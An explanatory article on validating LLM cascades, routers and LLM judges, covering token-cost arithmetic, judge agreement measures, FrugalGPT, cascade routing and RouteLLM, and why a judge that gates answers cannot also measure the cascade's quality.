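# Validating model cascades and LLM judges against real task quality

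## What model cascades, routers and LLM judges are

Model cascades and model routers are two ways of running a service on several large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants. A cheap model handles the requests it can answer well enough, and a strong model, which costs many times more, handles the rest. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two answers. Services that use cascades or routers usually rely on a judge to check whether the cheap model's answers were good enough. If the judge overrates those answers, costs fall and the service gets worse, but the quality reports don't show the decline.

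### One request, two designs

Suppose a customer of a broadband company writes: "I moved on the 3rd and you've billed me for both flats."

A router is a rule or small model that picks one model for a request before any answer exists, so it has little information besides the message itself. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the signals that routers use: text length, word rarity, or the predictions of a classifier trained on the models' past performance. This message is short and plain, so the router will probably send it to the cheap model, whose reply goes straight to the customer. If that reply explains how to read a bill but doesn't address the double charge, the router can't detect the failure.

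In a cascade, the cheap model always goes first. A quality estimator then scores its draft using, for example, the probabilities the model gave to its own words, a small trained classifier, or a judge. If the draft about reading a bill scores 0.4 and the company's threshold is 0.7, the system discards the draft and passes the request to the strong model, which is called escalation. The customer gets a better answer but waits for two models, and the company pays for both. According to Moslem and Kelleher, many production systems combine cascading with routing.

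### Why the choice pays

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's cheapest current Claude model, Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $0.50 per million output tokens (what it writes), according to its overview page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, costs $4 and $20, forty times as much. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, eighty times as much as Haiku, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

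Suppose the billing complaint, with the customer's account history and the company's standing instructions, comes to 1,500 tokens, and the reply to 300. Haiku 5.5 handles it for $0.0003 and Opus 5.5 for $0.012, so a million such requests cost $300 on Haiku and $12,000 on Opus. A router that sends 70% of them to Haiku and the rest to Opus costs $3,810, which is 68% less than using Opus alone. Haiku costs so little compared with Opus that the saving nearly equals the share of requests that never reach Opus. A cascade with the same split saves somewhat less, because it pays for a Haiku answer to every request, plus a quality check.

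The price gap is recent, at least at this provider. Before Haiku 5.5 came out on October 7, 2026, the cheapest current Claude model was Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, a quarter of the Opus price, and the same router would have saved a little over half. The gap also narrows for prompts over 100,000 tokens, where Haiku 5.5 costs five times its base rate and Opus is only eight times as expensive.

List prices can also mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use on a task. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, asked the model for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at several settings for how hard it should reason first. The lowest setting cost him 0.09 cents and the highest 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much, although the price per token was the same. Markus Eisele, in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, points out that the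 time people spend on repeated explanations and corrections can cancel out whatever a cheaper coding model saves. He would rather compare the cost of reaching a change he can accept. That seems the right unit for dashboards as well as for programmers, but it requires knowing which results are acceptable.

 A dashboard that only repeats the provider's price per token leaves that out.

### Where a frontier model acts as evaluator

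A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, can enter such a system as evaluator in three places.

A frontier model can act as the judge inside a cascade, reading each draft from the cheap model and deciding whether the customer sees it, but this is expensive. To check the reply about the double bill, Opus 5.5 would have to read the request and the draft, which total 1,800 tokens and cost $0.0072. That is 60% of the price of having Opus answer the customer directly, and it excludes the cost of writing the verdict. A cascade that saves much money therefore needs a cheaper quality estimator, and the frontier model tends to be used for work done once or occasionally.

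One such job is labelling a router's training data. The company has both models answer a few thousand old requests, then uses the frontier model to grade the answers. For each request, it records the cheapest model whose answer the judge graded good enough. This record is the routing label, and the frontier model that supplied it is the teacher. Moslem and Kelleher describe two routers, Hybrid-LLM and Arch-Router, trained only on preferences generated by a language model, and another, RouteLLM, trained on both human votes and a judge's verdicts.

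The frontier model can also grade a sample of routed traffic afterwards, say 500 of last week's replies, to show whether quality has held up. Sellers of routers encourage checks of this general kind. In *Model router in Foundry Models*, a November 2026 post about its router product, Microsoft invites customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workload.

An audit can miss a router's mistakes when the same model labels the router's training data and later grades the replies. Suppose a judge accepts any polite, fluent reply about billing, even if it doesn't deal with the charge. It labels billing complaints as safe for the cheap model, so the router learns to send them there. The same judge then passes the cheap model's replies. The audit confirms the router's choices because the labels and the grades share the same mistake, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look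 more certain.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores a single answer or marks it pass or fail. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Evaluators usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons a system wins against a baseline, counting a tie as half a win.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between pointwise and pairwise judging. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparisons detect finer differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pairwise judges can also favour an answer because of its position. When the researchers swapped the order of two very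 similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. They proposed asking the judge in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer is preferred both times.

For routing, pointwise and pairwise judgments measure different things. A company that wants to know whether the cheap model is good enough needs pointwise judgments. In pairwise comparisons, the strong model may win most of the time because its replies are fuller and better organised, even where the cheap model's reply would have been adequate. A router trained on those wins would escalate too many queries. A 50% win rate also doesn't show whether the replies are correct, because two models can split the wins evenly when both are right or both are wrong.

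Either format can include a reference answer in the judge's prompt, which helps a great deal on questions with a definite solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, with the answers to each question shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings, but in only 3 when it first solved the problem separately and its solution was included in the judging prompt.

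### What to check a judge against

The cleanest standard is an answer key, a set of known correct answers that a program can check responses against. Checking takes little effort, and fluent prose doesn't affect the result. But few support requests have an answer key, and a key covers only what its makers could reduce to a checkable answer. It can miss how well a model converses, for example. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant, with Vicuna-7B, a smaller model that was. LLaMA scored higher on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 47.0 to 37.3, but on open-ended conversation GPT-4 gave it 2.6 points out of 10 and Vicuna 6.0.

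An expert label is a verdict from a person qualified in the subject, here perhaps a senior billing agent. Experts can tell whether a reply is complete and whether its advice suits the case. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement we can expect from an LLM judge. They also see only the text, so they may approve a reply that leaves the customer confused.

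The outcome is what happened after the reply, such as whether the customer got the refund and whether they wrote again. It comes closest to what the company is paying for, but it arrives late and is hard to interpret. A customer who stops writing may have given up, and a refund may go through whatever the reply said. Live traffic also shows the outcome only for the model that answered. Moslem and Kelleher describe attempts to train routers on such logs, which requires a statistical correction because the old system chose which model got each request.

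Whichever standard a company uses, it should check the judge separately on the cheap model's answers and on the strong model's. A judge that is more lenient towards one model can look accurate overall but still get the difference between the two wrong.

### Measuring agreement

Take 100 replies from the cheap model. A billing expert finds 90 good and 10 bad. The judge passes all 100.

Raw agreement, the share of replies on which judge and expert give the same verdict, is 90%. It sounds respectable, but a rubber stamp would do as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

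kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' rates for each verdict, added across the verdicts. The expert passes 90% and the judge passes 100%, so the product for "good" is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. The expert fails 10% and the judge fails none, so the product for "bad" is 0. Chance agreement is 0.9, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

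Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a judge passes, here 90 of 90, or 100%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 0 of 10. A cascade using this judge would never escalate, so all ten bad answers would reach customers.

Compare a stricter judge that passes 81 of the 90 good replies and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones:

| | Judge that passes everything | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
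| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Good replies escalated needlessly | 0 | 9 |
| Bad replies sent to customers | 10 | 2 |

The useless judge scores higher on raw agreement. Kappa ranks the two judges correctly, but it depends on how common bad replies are. If half of the replies were bad, the stricter judge would have a kappa of 0.70 with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative for setting up a cascade, because they translate directly into wasted escalations and bad replies let through.

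Correlation is another common measure, but a judge can correlate perfectly with human graders while marking every answer too harshly or too leniently (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025, *Judge's Verdict*). A cascade with a fixed score threshold would then escalate far too many answers or far too few.

### How LLM judges caught on

The use of LLMs as judges spread after a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, on subjects from roleplay to maths, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choices 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result made LLM judges an attractive substitute for paid graders.

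With ties included, agreement on the first part of each question was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, against 33% for random verdicts. Agreement approached 100% when one model was much better than the other and fell to about 70% when the two were close in quality. A cheap model worth routing to is often close to the strong one on the requests it receives. The human verdicts recorded which answer people preferred, which can differ from which answer is correct.

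Later work tested directly whether judges could recognise correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) used difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, built so that correctness decided which should win. GPT-4o, a newer model than the MT-Bench judge, picked the right one about 57% of the time when prompted to write its own reference answer first, while guessing would get about half. Judges did much better in a study by Han and colleagues, which compared 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with them about as well. However, those judges had the correct answer in their prompt, which is usually unavailable to a judge checking a reply about a double-billed flat.

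## FrugalGPT: trying the cheap model first and escalating on a low score

FrugalGPT is a cascade that researchers still used as a baseline in 2026. It has no correct answer to check a draft against, so it uses a small model to predict whether the draft is right. That model is trained on old requests for which the operator has the correct answers. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) described the method when GPT-4 was new and expensive, and estimated that a small business answering 360,000 customer questions a month with GPT-4 would pay about $21,200. The journal version (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) gave the March 2023 price of a million input tokens as $30 for GPT-4 and $0.20 for GPT-J, a small open model.

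### How the cascade works

In HEADLINES, one of the test tasks, the system reads a news headline about gold and classifies the price trend as up, down, neutral, or none of these.

The system first sends the headline to GPT-J. A quality estimator, which Chen and colleagues call a scorer, takes the headline and GPT-J's answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.96, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it sends the headline to J1-L, a model from AI21, and returns that model's answer if it scores above 0.37. If it doesn't, the system sends the headline to GPT-4 and returns the answer without scoring it.

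The scorer is DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, which costs very little to run compared with a call to any of the other three models. Chen and colleagues ran those three models on half of the headlines in the dataset and graded the answers against the answer key, without using a frontier model. They then trained the scorer to predict from a headline and an answer whether the answer was right.

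The operator sets a budget, and an optimizer chooses the rest: which models to use, in what order, and the threshold after each. It solves this problem on the training half:

maximise the expected share of correct answers, subject to average cost per request ≤ budget

Every request goes through the models in the same order, and only the stopping point varies. Chen and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard even with a perfect scorer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. To make the search manageable, their optimizer considers only the few successors to each model that most often answer correctly when that model is wrong. It also measures accuracy at only a few thresholds and interpolates between them.

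On about 6% of the headlines in the HEADLINES dataset, GPT-4 was wrong and the cheaper GPT-J was right, so a cascade that stops at the right model can be more accurate than GPT-4 alone. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, FrugalGPT's cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4. About a third of the headlines went on to J1-L, and 16.6% reached GPT-4.

### Where the 98% comes from

The paper's best-known claim is a cost cut of up to 98%. It comes from HEADLINES too, but from a different setting, in which the cascade only had to match GPT-4's accuracy. The journal version gives the cost of matching the best single model on five datasets:

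| Dataset | Task | Best single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEADLINES | Gold-price headlines, four labels | GPT-4 | $33.10 | $0.60 | 98.3% |
| AGNEWS | News topics, four labels | GPT-4 | $64.60 | $15.90 | 75.4% |
| OVERRULING | Whether a sentence overrules an earlier case | GPT-4 | $9.70 | $2.60 | 73.3% |
| COQA | Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.50 | $29.60 | 59.2% |
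| SCIQ | Science questions | GPT-3 | $132.40 | $63.10 | 52.3% |

The savings are smallest on COQA and SCIQ, where the models write an answer instead of choosing a label.

A cascade that spends $0.60 where GPT-4 would cost $33.10 can send GPT-4 at most about 2% of the headlines, assuming they are of ordinary length. Cheaper models answered the rest. The 98% saving therefore mostly shows that this task rarely needed GPT-4, as long as the cascade could identify which of the cheaper models' answers were correct.

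The scorer also had an advantage over GPT-4 because it learned from some 5,000 labelled headlines, while the prompt for GPT-4 contained eight examples. Some of the labels are odd. For example, "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data" is labelled "down", although "off the lows" normally means that a price has risen. The cascade gave the expected label for this headline and GPT-4 did not. A scorer trained on thousands of the dataset's labels can learn its conventions, and I suspect that this explains some of the 1.5%.

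A company with that many labelled headlines could also train a small classifier to label new ones instead of using language models, but this wouldn't work for replies to billing complaints.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the scorer. They replaced it with GPT-J's average log probability, a measure of how probable the model's output was under the model itself, and escalated straight to GPT-4. This cascade matched GPT-4 with savings of 60% instead of more than 90%. A smaller scorer with 11 million parameters also gave worse results than DistilBERT. A rerun with models from 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again matched the best single model for less than a tenth of its cost on HEADLINES and SCIQ.

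According to the 2023 paper, the main limitation is that the cascade needs labelled examples that resemble the requests it will receive. In the journal version, performance held up when the mix of labels in the test headlines was changed, but this was a mild test because the requests were still headlines about gold.

### What a cascade costs per request

Let c_cheap be the average cost of an answer from the cheap model, c_judge the cost of checking it (with a small scorer or a full LLM judge), and c_strong the cost of an answer from the strong model. Let e be the share of requests that the system escalates. Every request incurs the first two costs, and only the escalated ones incur the third:

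cost per request = c_cheap + c_judge + e × c_strong

Using the strong model for everything costs c_strong per request. The cascade is cheaper when c_cheap + c_judge + e × c_strong < c_strong, which rearranges to

e < 1 − (c_cheap + c_judge) / c_strong

If the cheap model costs 1 per request, the check 0.5 and the expensive model 10, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates less than 1 − 1.5/10, or 85%, of requests. If a frontier model does the checking at a cost of 4, that limit drops to 1 − 5/10, or 50%. At an escalation rate of 28%, the cascade costs 4.3 per request with the cheap check and 7.8 with the frontier judge, so the saving falls from 57% to 22%.

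The limit is tighter at the broadband company's prices. Having Opus 5.5 check a Haiku 5.5 draft costs 60% as much as an Opus reply. At that price, the cascade costs more than sending every request straight to Opus once it escalates more than 37.5% of them. With a scorer that costs almost nothing, the limit is about 97%.

In the formula's escalation term, c_strong should be the strong model's average cost on the escalated requests, which may need longer answers than the rest. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, checked whether the strong model's cost varied with the cheap model's confidence. The median correlation across model pairs was weak on four benchmarks, between 0.06 and 0.15 in size, but reached 0.32 on programming problems.

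### Why the gate can't grade itself

The cost formula contains no term for quality, so a cascade that never escalates scores best on it. Judging whether the accepted answers are good requires a separate measure.

Suppose the cheap model answers 1,000 requests and gets 700 right. The scorer sorts the answers like this:

| | Accepted | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
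| Cheap model wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The scorer's sensitivity is 90% (630 of 700) and its specificity is 70% (210 of 300). Of the 720 accepted answers, 630 are right, so their true accuracy is 87.5%, up from the 70% that customers would get from the cheap model with no scorer.

To produce a quality report, the operator runs the same scorer, with the same threshold, over the 720 accepted answers. They all pass again, so the report shows 100%. It misses the 90 wrong answers because the scorer gives them passing scores both times. If a change to the cheap model doubled the number of wrong answers that pass, the report would still show 100%. An LLM judge whose verdicts vary slightly between runs might give 97%, which looks more believable but is hardly more informative.

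The strong model's answers reduce the error but don't remove it. If the strong model gets 252 of the 280 escalated requests right, the whole system gives 882 correct answers, or 88.2%. If the scorer makes errors at the same rates on the strong model's answers, it passes about 235 of the 280, and the system's reported quality is 95.5%.

A different judge would do better if its mistakes were independent of the scorer's. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would pass 567 of the 630 right answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, for an estimated accuracy of 82.5%. That is five points too low, but the estimate would fall if the answers got worse, and an operator who knew the judge's error rates could correct it. Independence is hard to achieve, though, if the scorer was trained on that judge's verdicts.

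So the judge that accepts answers in a cascade shouldn't also measure the cascade's quality. A sample of accepted answers needs a grade from a source that had no part in accepting them, such as an answer key, an expert or a later outcome. Even a small sample helps here, since an accurate grader would find 12 or 13 wrong answers among 100 accepted ones on average. Chen and colleagues used their scorer to decide which answers to accept, but measured quality against the answer key, on the half of each dataset that they had held back from training.

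### Estimating quality before and after the answer

FrugalGPT decides whether to escalate based on how good the current answer looks, without considering whether the next model would do better on that request. If both models would fail, escalating only adds cost. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) works out what an optimal system would do instead.

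Their theory uses two kinds of quality estimate, one made from the request alone and one made after reading an answer. A router has only the first. Its best policy is to pick the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

where λ sets how much quality is worth giving up to save a unit of cost. (When models tie, the router may have to choose between them at random to use the budget exactly.) A cascade applies the same rule again after each answer, with updated estimates, and compares stopping with continuing.

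Suppose a cheap model costs 1 and a strong model costs 2. After reading the cheap model's answer, the system estimates its quality at 0.3 and expects 0.6 if it also runs the strong model. With λ as the weight on cost, stopping is worth 0.3 − λ and continuing is worth 0.6 − 3λ, since continuing means paying for both models. The two options are equal when λ is 0.15. When λ is 0.1, the system should continue, because continuing is worth 0.3 and stopping is worth 0.2. When λ is 1, cost matters much more, and the system should return the cheap model's answer despite its low estimated quality.

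Dekoninck and colleagues then drop the fixed order. In their method, cascade routing, the system can start with any model, skip some, or go back to a cheaper one after a strong model fails. They prove that cascade routing is optimal for a given set of estimates, so its performance depends on how good those estimates are.

To measure that dependence, they simulated estimators of varying quality by adding random noise to the true scores in RouterBench, a collection of benchmark questions with stored answers from eleven models. They measured the area under the curve of quality against cost, which is the average quality over a range of budgets. Mixing models without looking at the request scored 70.5%. Cascade routing scored 87.3% with low noise and 74.2% with high noise, so the noisier estimates removed more than three quarters of the gain over mixing.

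The largest improvement, about 14 points, came on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. With ten models, cascade routing scored 54.2%, against 40.5% for routing. An ordinary threshold cascade scored 38.5%, slightly worse than mixing models blindly, even though it had a perfect quality estimator. The estimator gave only pass or fail, so the threshold could be set either to accept every answer or to accept only correct fixes, and the second setting means paying to run every model on bugs that none of them can fix.

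That perfect estimator consisted of the benchmark's own tests, which also did the final grading. Because the tests are the answer key, the reported accuracy is sound, unlike the 100% in the example above. The savings may not carry over to a team with a new bug, because it doesn't have those tests. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that writing a test that reproduces a bug is often easier than fixing it, which is fair, but such tests will sometimes be wrong. On multiple-choice and reasoning benchmarks, where they built estimators from the models' token probabilities, cascade routing beat the alternatives by at most 1.2%. Support replies look more like those benchmarks than like bug fixing with the answer key available.

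### When a router beats the cascade

If routing costs almost nothing, a router that sends the same share e of requests to the strong model costs (1 − e) × c_cheap + e × c_strong per request. Suppose the cheap model costs 1, the scorer 0.5 and the strong model 10, and 28% of requests go to the strong model. The router then costs 3.52 per request and the cascade 4.3. To justify the extra cost, the cascade has to be better than the router at choosing which requests to escalate.

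Bouchard tested whether it does, using eight models and five benchmarks. The cascades escalated when the cheap model was uncertain, meaning that its probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens. The router was deliberately simple. It turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the question's meaning, and a basic statistical model used those numbers to predict which language models would answer correctly. The table shows how much each method cut costs, compared with always using the most accurate model, when it had to reach 90% of ceiling quality.

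| Benchmark | Best two-model cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.1% | 64.9% |

A second measure was the gain over random escalation across all budgets. The router scored higher on every benchmark except TriviaQA, though on MATH the margin was 0.394 to 0.393. On TriviaQA, the embeddings contained almost no information about which questions a model would get right. Four of the benchmarks used exact matching, a maths checker or program tests for grading. SimpleQA, where the router had one of its clearest leads, used an LLM judge.

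When Bouchard used the router's embedding-based predictions to trigger escalation inside a cascade, they did worse than the uncertainty scores on four of the five benchmarks, so better information doesn't explain why the router beat the cascades. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Bouchard concludes that paying for the cheap model first limits cascades more than a shortage of intermediate models does. However, the router could also choose among all the models in the pool for each question, while each of these cascades had two.

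How much this matters depends on prices. When Haiku costs a fortieth as much as Opus, discarding some of its replies wastes little money, but escalated requests still take longer.

In an October 2026 revision of Bouchard's paper, allowing more than two models in a cascade did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 percentage points. With simulated scores, extra models helped when a low score meant only that the current model was wrong, but the benefit disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared. This may explain the result, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the next.

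### Routing first, then escalating

CRE-Router, from *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. It is designed for telecoms operators that run open models on their own hardware, so it measures processing time rather than price. It groups similar questions into clusters and assigns each cluster to the model with the best balance of error and processing time, within a set limit on that time. Questions from a hard cluster go straight to the strong model. For the others, a small trained classifier uses the answer to estimate the chance that it is correct, and the router escalates the question if that chance is below 50%.

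The main test used 201 telecoms maths problems, with an answer counting as correct if it came within 1% of the answer key. Under a budget of 20 milliseconds per output token:

| System | Accuracy | Time per token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRE-Router | 64.2% | 19.1 ms | 139 s |
| Its strong model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
| FrugalGPT, rebuilt on the same models | 50.9% | 14.4 ms | 64 s |
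| Gemma4-26B without reasoning | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |

CRE-Router took about a third less time per token than its strong model, and the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. But the comparison depends heavily on whether time is measured per token or per request. Gemma4-26B (last row), used alone and without extended reasoning, was about as accurate and finished each request in roughly a quarter of the time because its answers were short.

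FrugalGPT could have used as much time per token as CRE-Router but used less. Its fitted cascade accepted most answers from its first model, which got fewer than half of the questions right. On a second benchmark of telecoms knowledge, Moslem and colleagues found a cause similar to the gate-and-grade problem. FrugalGPT's scorers had already seen the training answers, so the cascade looked more accurate than the best model alone on those answers. On new questions, its accuracy never exceeded 70.4%, while the best model reached 76.8%.

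Moslem and colleagues also compared their quality estimator with random escalation, a check that any cascade should have to pass. On the maths problems, accuracy was 58.9% with no escalation, 62.5% when the system escalated the same number of answers at random, and 64.2% with the estimator. Most of the improvement came from using the strong model more often, and the estimator's extra 1.7 points could be chance (95% interval −0.1 to 3.5). On AIME, a mathematics competition, the estimator beat random escalation by 6.1 points, but escalating the longest answers first worked just as well.

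### Removing the quality estimator

*RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a more accurate quality estimator can produce worse decisions. Suppose continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. One estimator predicts −0.10 for continuing and 0 for stopping, with a total squared error of 0.04, and the system wrongly stops. Another predicts 0.25 and 0.15, with a larger total squared error of 0.045, and the system correctly continues. Only errors that change the order of the options affect what the system does.

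They therefore train a program to make the decision directly, using reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. At each step it receives the request, the current answer, the models already tried and the money spent. It then stops or calls any model it hasn't used yet. The reward combines the answer's benchmark score with its cost. The trained program uses no separate estimator or threshold.

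Huang and colleagues tested this on ten benchmarks with thirteen models and report that it outperformed strong existing routers. The baseline results show little room for savings at this level of quality. GPT-5 alone averaged 65.12 at a cost of 124.81, and FrugalGPT averaged 66.36 at 124.31, a slightly better score for 0.4% less money. HybridLLM exactly matched GPT-5's score on every benchmark at almost the same cost, which suggests that it sent everything to GPT-5. The 0.4% saving isn't directly comparable to the 98% saving reported in 2023, because these tasks are much harder than labelling gold headlines and the comparison doesn't hold accuracy fixed.

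A system without the estimator still needs a grader, because calculating the reward during training requires a score for every answer. For most of the ten benchmarks, an answer key or tests can provide that score. An LLM judge normally scores answers to ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests. A company training such a system on its support replies would probably have to use a judge for all of them, and the system would learn to stop at any answer the judge passes.

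## RouteLLM: a router trained on a frontier model's verdicts

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained a router to choose between GPT-4, the strong model, and Mixtral 8x7B, a cheap open model. They estimated that GPT-4 cost $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral $0.24. GPT-4 was also the judge that labelled much of the training data, and it graded one of the three tests. A router might therefore score well on that test because it has learned GPT-4's preferences as a judge.

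### Predicting which model would win

For each request, the router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the cheap model's. The operator sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the rule is:

send to the strong model if P(strong wins | request) ≥ α, otherwise to the cheap model

If the router gives GPT-4 a 35% chance of writing the better reply to the billing complaint and α is 0.6, the complaint goes to Mixtral. Raising α sends more queries to Mixtral, which saves money but lowers quality, so one trained router can serve any budget.

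Each training example consists of a request and a result: the strong model won, the cheap model won, or they tied. Training adjusts the router to make the recorded results as probable as possible under its predictions. Ong and colleagues left the models' answers out of the training data, so the router has to learn from the request alone where the two models differ.

### Human votes and $700 of judge labels

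The human data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 votes, then removed very short prompts and set 5,000 votes aside for validation. This left 65,000 votes across 64 models. The average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, so there were far too few contests between GPT-4 and Mixtral to train a router. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. A vote for Claude 1 over GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, counts as a vote for a strong model over a weak one.

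For its judge labels, RouteLLM took requests from Nectar, a public dataset that already contained GPT-4's answers, and had Mixtral answer the same requests. GPT-4 then picked the better answer in each pair, which produced about 120,000 labels for about $700, or 0.6 cents each. RouteLLM followed the precautions against judge bias that Zheng and colleagues had recommended.

A third source of labels was the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Ong and colleagues used the key to grade both models' answers to about 1,500 validation questions and recorded which model did better on each. They added either these labels or the judge's labels to the human votes, but never both.

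They compared four types of router:

| Router | How it estimates the win probability | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Gives more weight to past results on requests that resemble the new one | $39.26 |
| Matrix factorization | Turns models and requests into lists of numbers and learns a score for each combination | $3.32 |
| BERT classifier | Trains a small language model to classify requests | $3.19 |
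| Causal LLM classifier | Trains Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, to output the likely winner | $5.23 |

Even the most expensive of these adds at most 0.4% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer.

### Two measures of a router

Performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where a router's quality falls between those of its two models:

PGR = (router's score − cheap model's score) / (strong model's score − cheap model's score)

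A PGR of 0 means the router does no better than the cheap model, and 1 means it matches the strong one. The second measure, CPT(50%), is the smallest share of requests that must go to the strong model to recover half the gap between the two models. A router that assigns requests at random needs about 50%, and a good router needs less.

Recovering half the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 can sound like a bigger gain than it is. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored 9.3 out of 10, and a router that recovered half the gap scored 8.8, which Ong and colleagues describe as 95% of GPT-4's quality. These scores imply that Mixtral alone got about 8.3, or 89% by the same measure.

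### Results with a judge and with answer keys

The table gives CPT(50%), so lower is better. A GPT-4 judge graded MT-Bench, while GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU have answer keys.

| Test | Training data | Similarity ranking | Matrix factorization | BERT | Causal LLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes | 37.9% | 25.3% | 78.1% | 28.8% | 49.0% |
| MT-Bench | Votes + judge labels | 23.2% | 13.4% | 19.6% | 31.5% | 49.0% |
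| GSM8K | Votes | 54.4% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K | Votes + judge labels | 41.2% | 38.8% | 44.8% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MMLU | Votes | 55.8% | 45.0% | 49.4% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| MMLU | Votes + answer-key labels | 35.4% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% |

On MT-Bench, the judge labels nearly halved the share of GPT-4 calls that the best router needed, from 25.3% to 13.4%. The BERT router went from much worse than random to second best. The causal LLM router did slightly worse on this measure, although its average PGR across all budgets rose from 0.573 to 0.679. MT-Bench has only 160 questions, so 13.4% is about 21 questions, and Ong and colleagues give a margin of error only for the random router (four points either way).

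On GSM8K, all four routers were worse than random when trained on human votes alone, and adding the judge's labels made all four better than random. The best router then needed to send 33.6% of calls to GPT-4. The gain is smaller than on MT-Bench, but it is measured in correct answers.

Ong and colleagues didn't use judge labels for the MMLU results, so those results aren't evidence about judge labels. About 1,500 answer-key labels, roughly 2% of the training data, brought three of the routers down to about 35%. These labels came from the same benchmark as the test, which gave them an advantage. They also cost little to produce. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends building routing labels from answer keys wherever they exist.

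The paper's abstract says that routing can cut costs by more than half without sacrificing quality. Only the MT-Bench results support a figure that large. To recover half the gap, the best router made 3.66 times fewer GPT-4 calls than random routing on MT-Bench, 1.49 times fewer on GSM8K and 1.41 times fewer on MMLU. To recover 80% of the gap, the figures relative to random routing were 2.49, 1.27 and 1.14. Compared with using GPT-4 for everything, the best MT-Bench router would cost about 86% less but give up half of GPT-4's advantage.

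Later tests with more models were less encouraging about routers in general. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RouteLLM and five other routers with 13 leading models on ten difficult datasets. Several recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers score a few points above the best single model but about twenty points below an ideal router, which picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one.

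### Is the MT-Bench result circular?

GPT-4 was the strong model in the routing pair, labelled the training data and graded the answers on MT-Bench, so any bias towards its own answers would affect both the labels and the grades, as with the lenient billing judge earlier.

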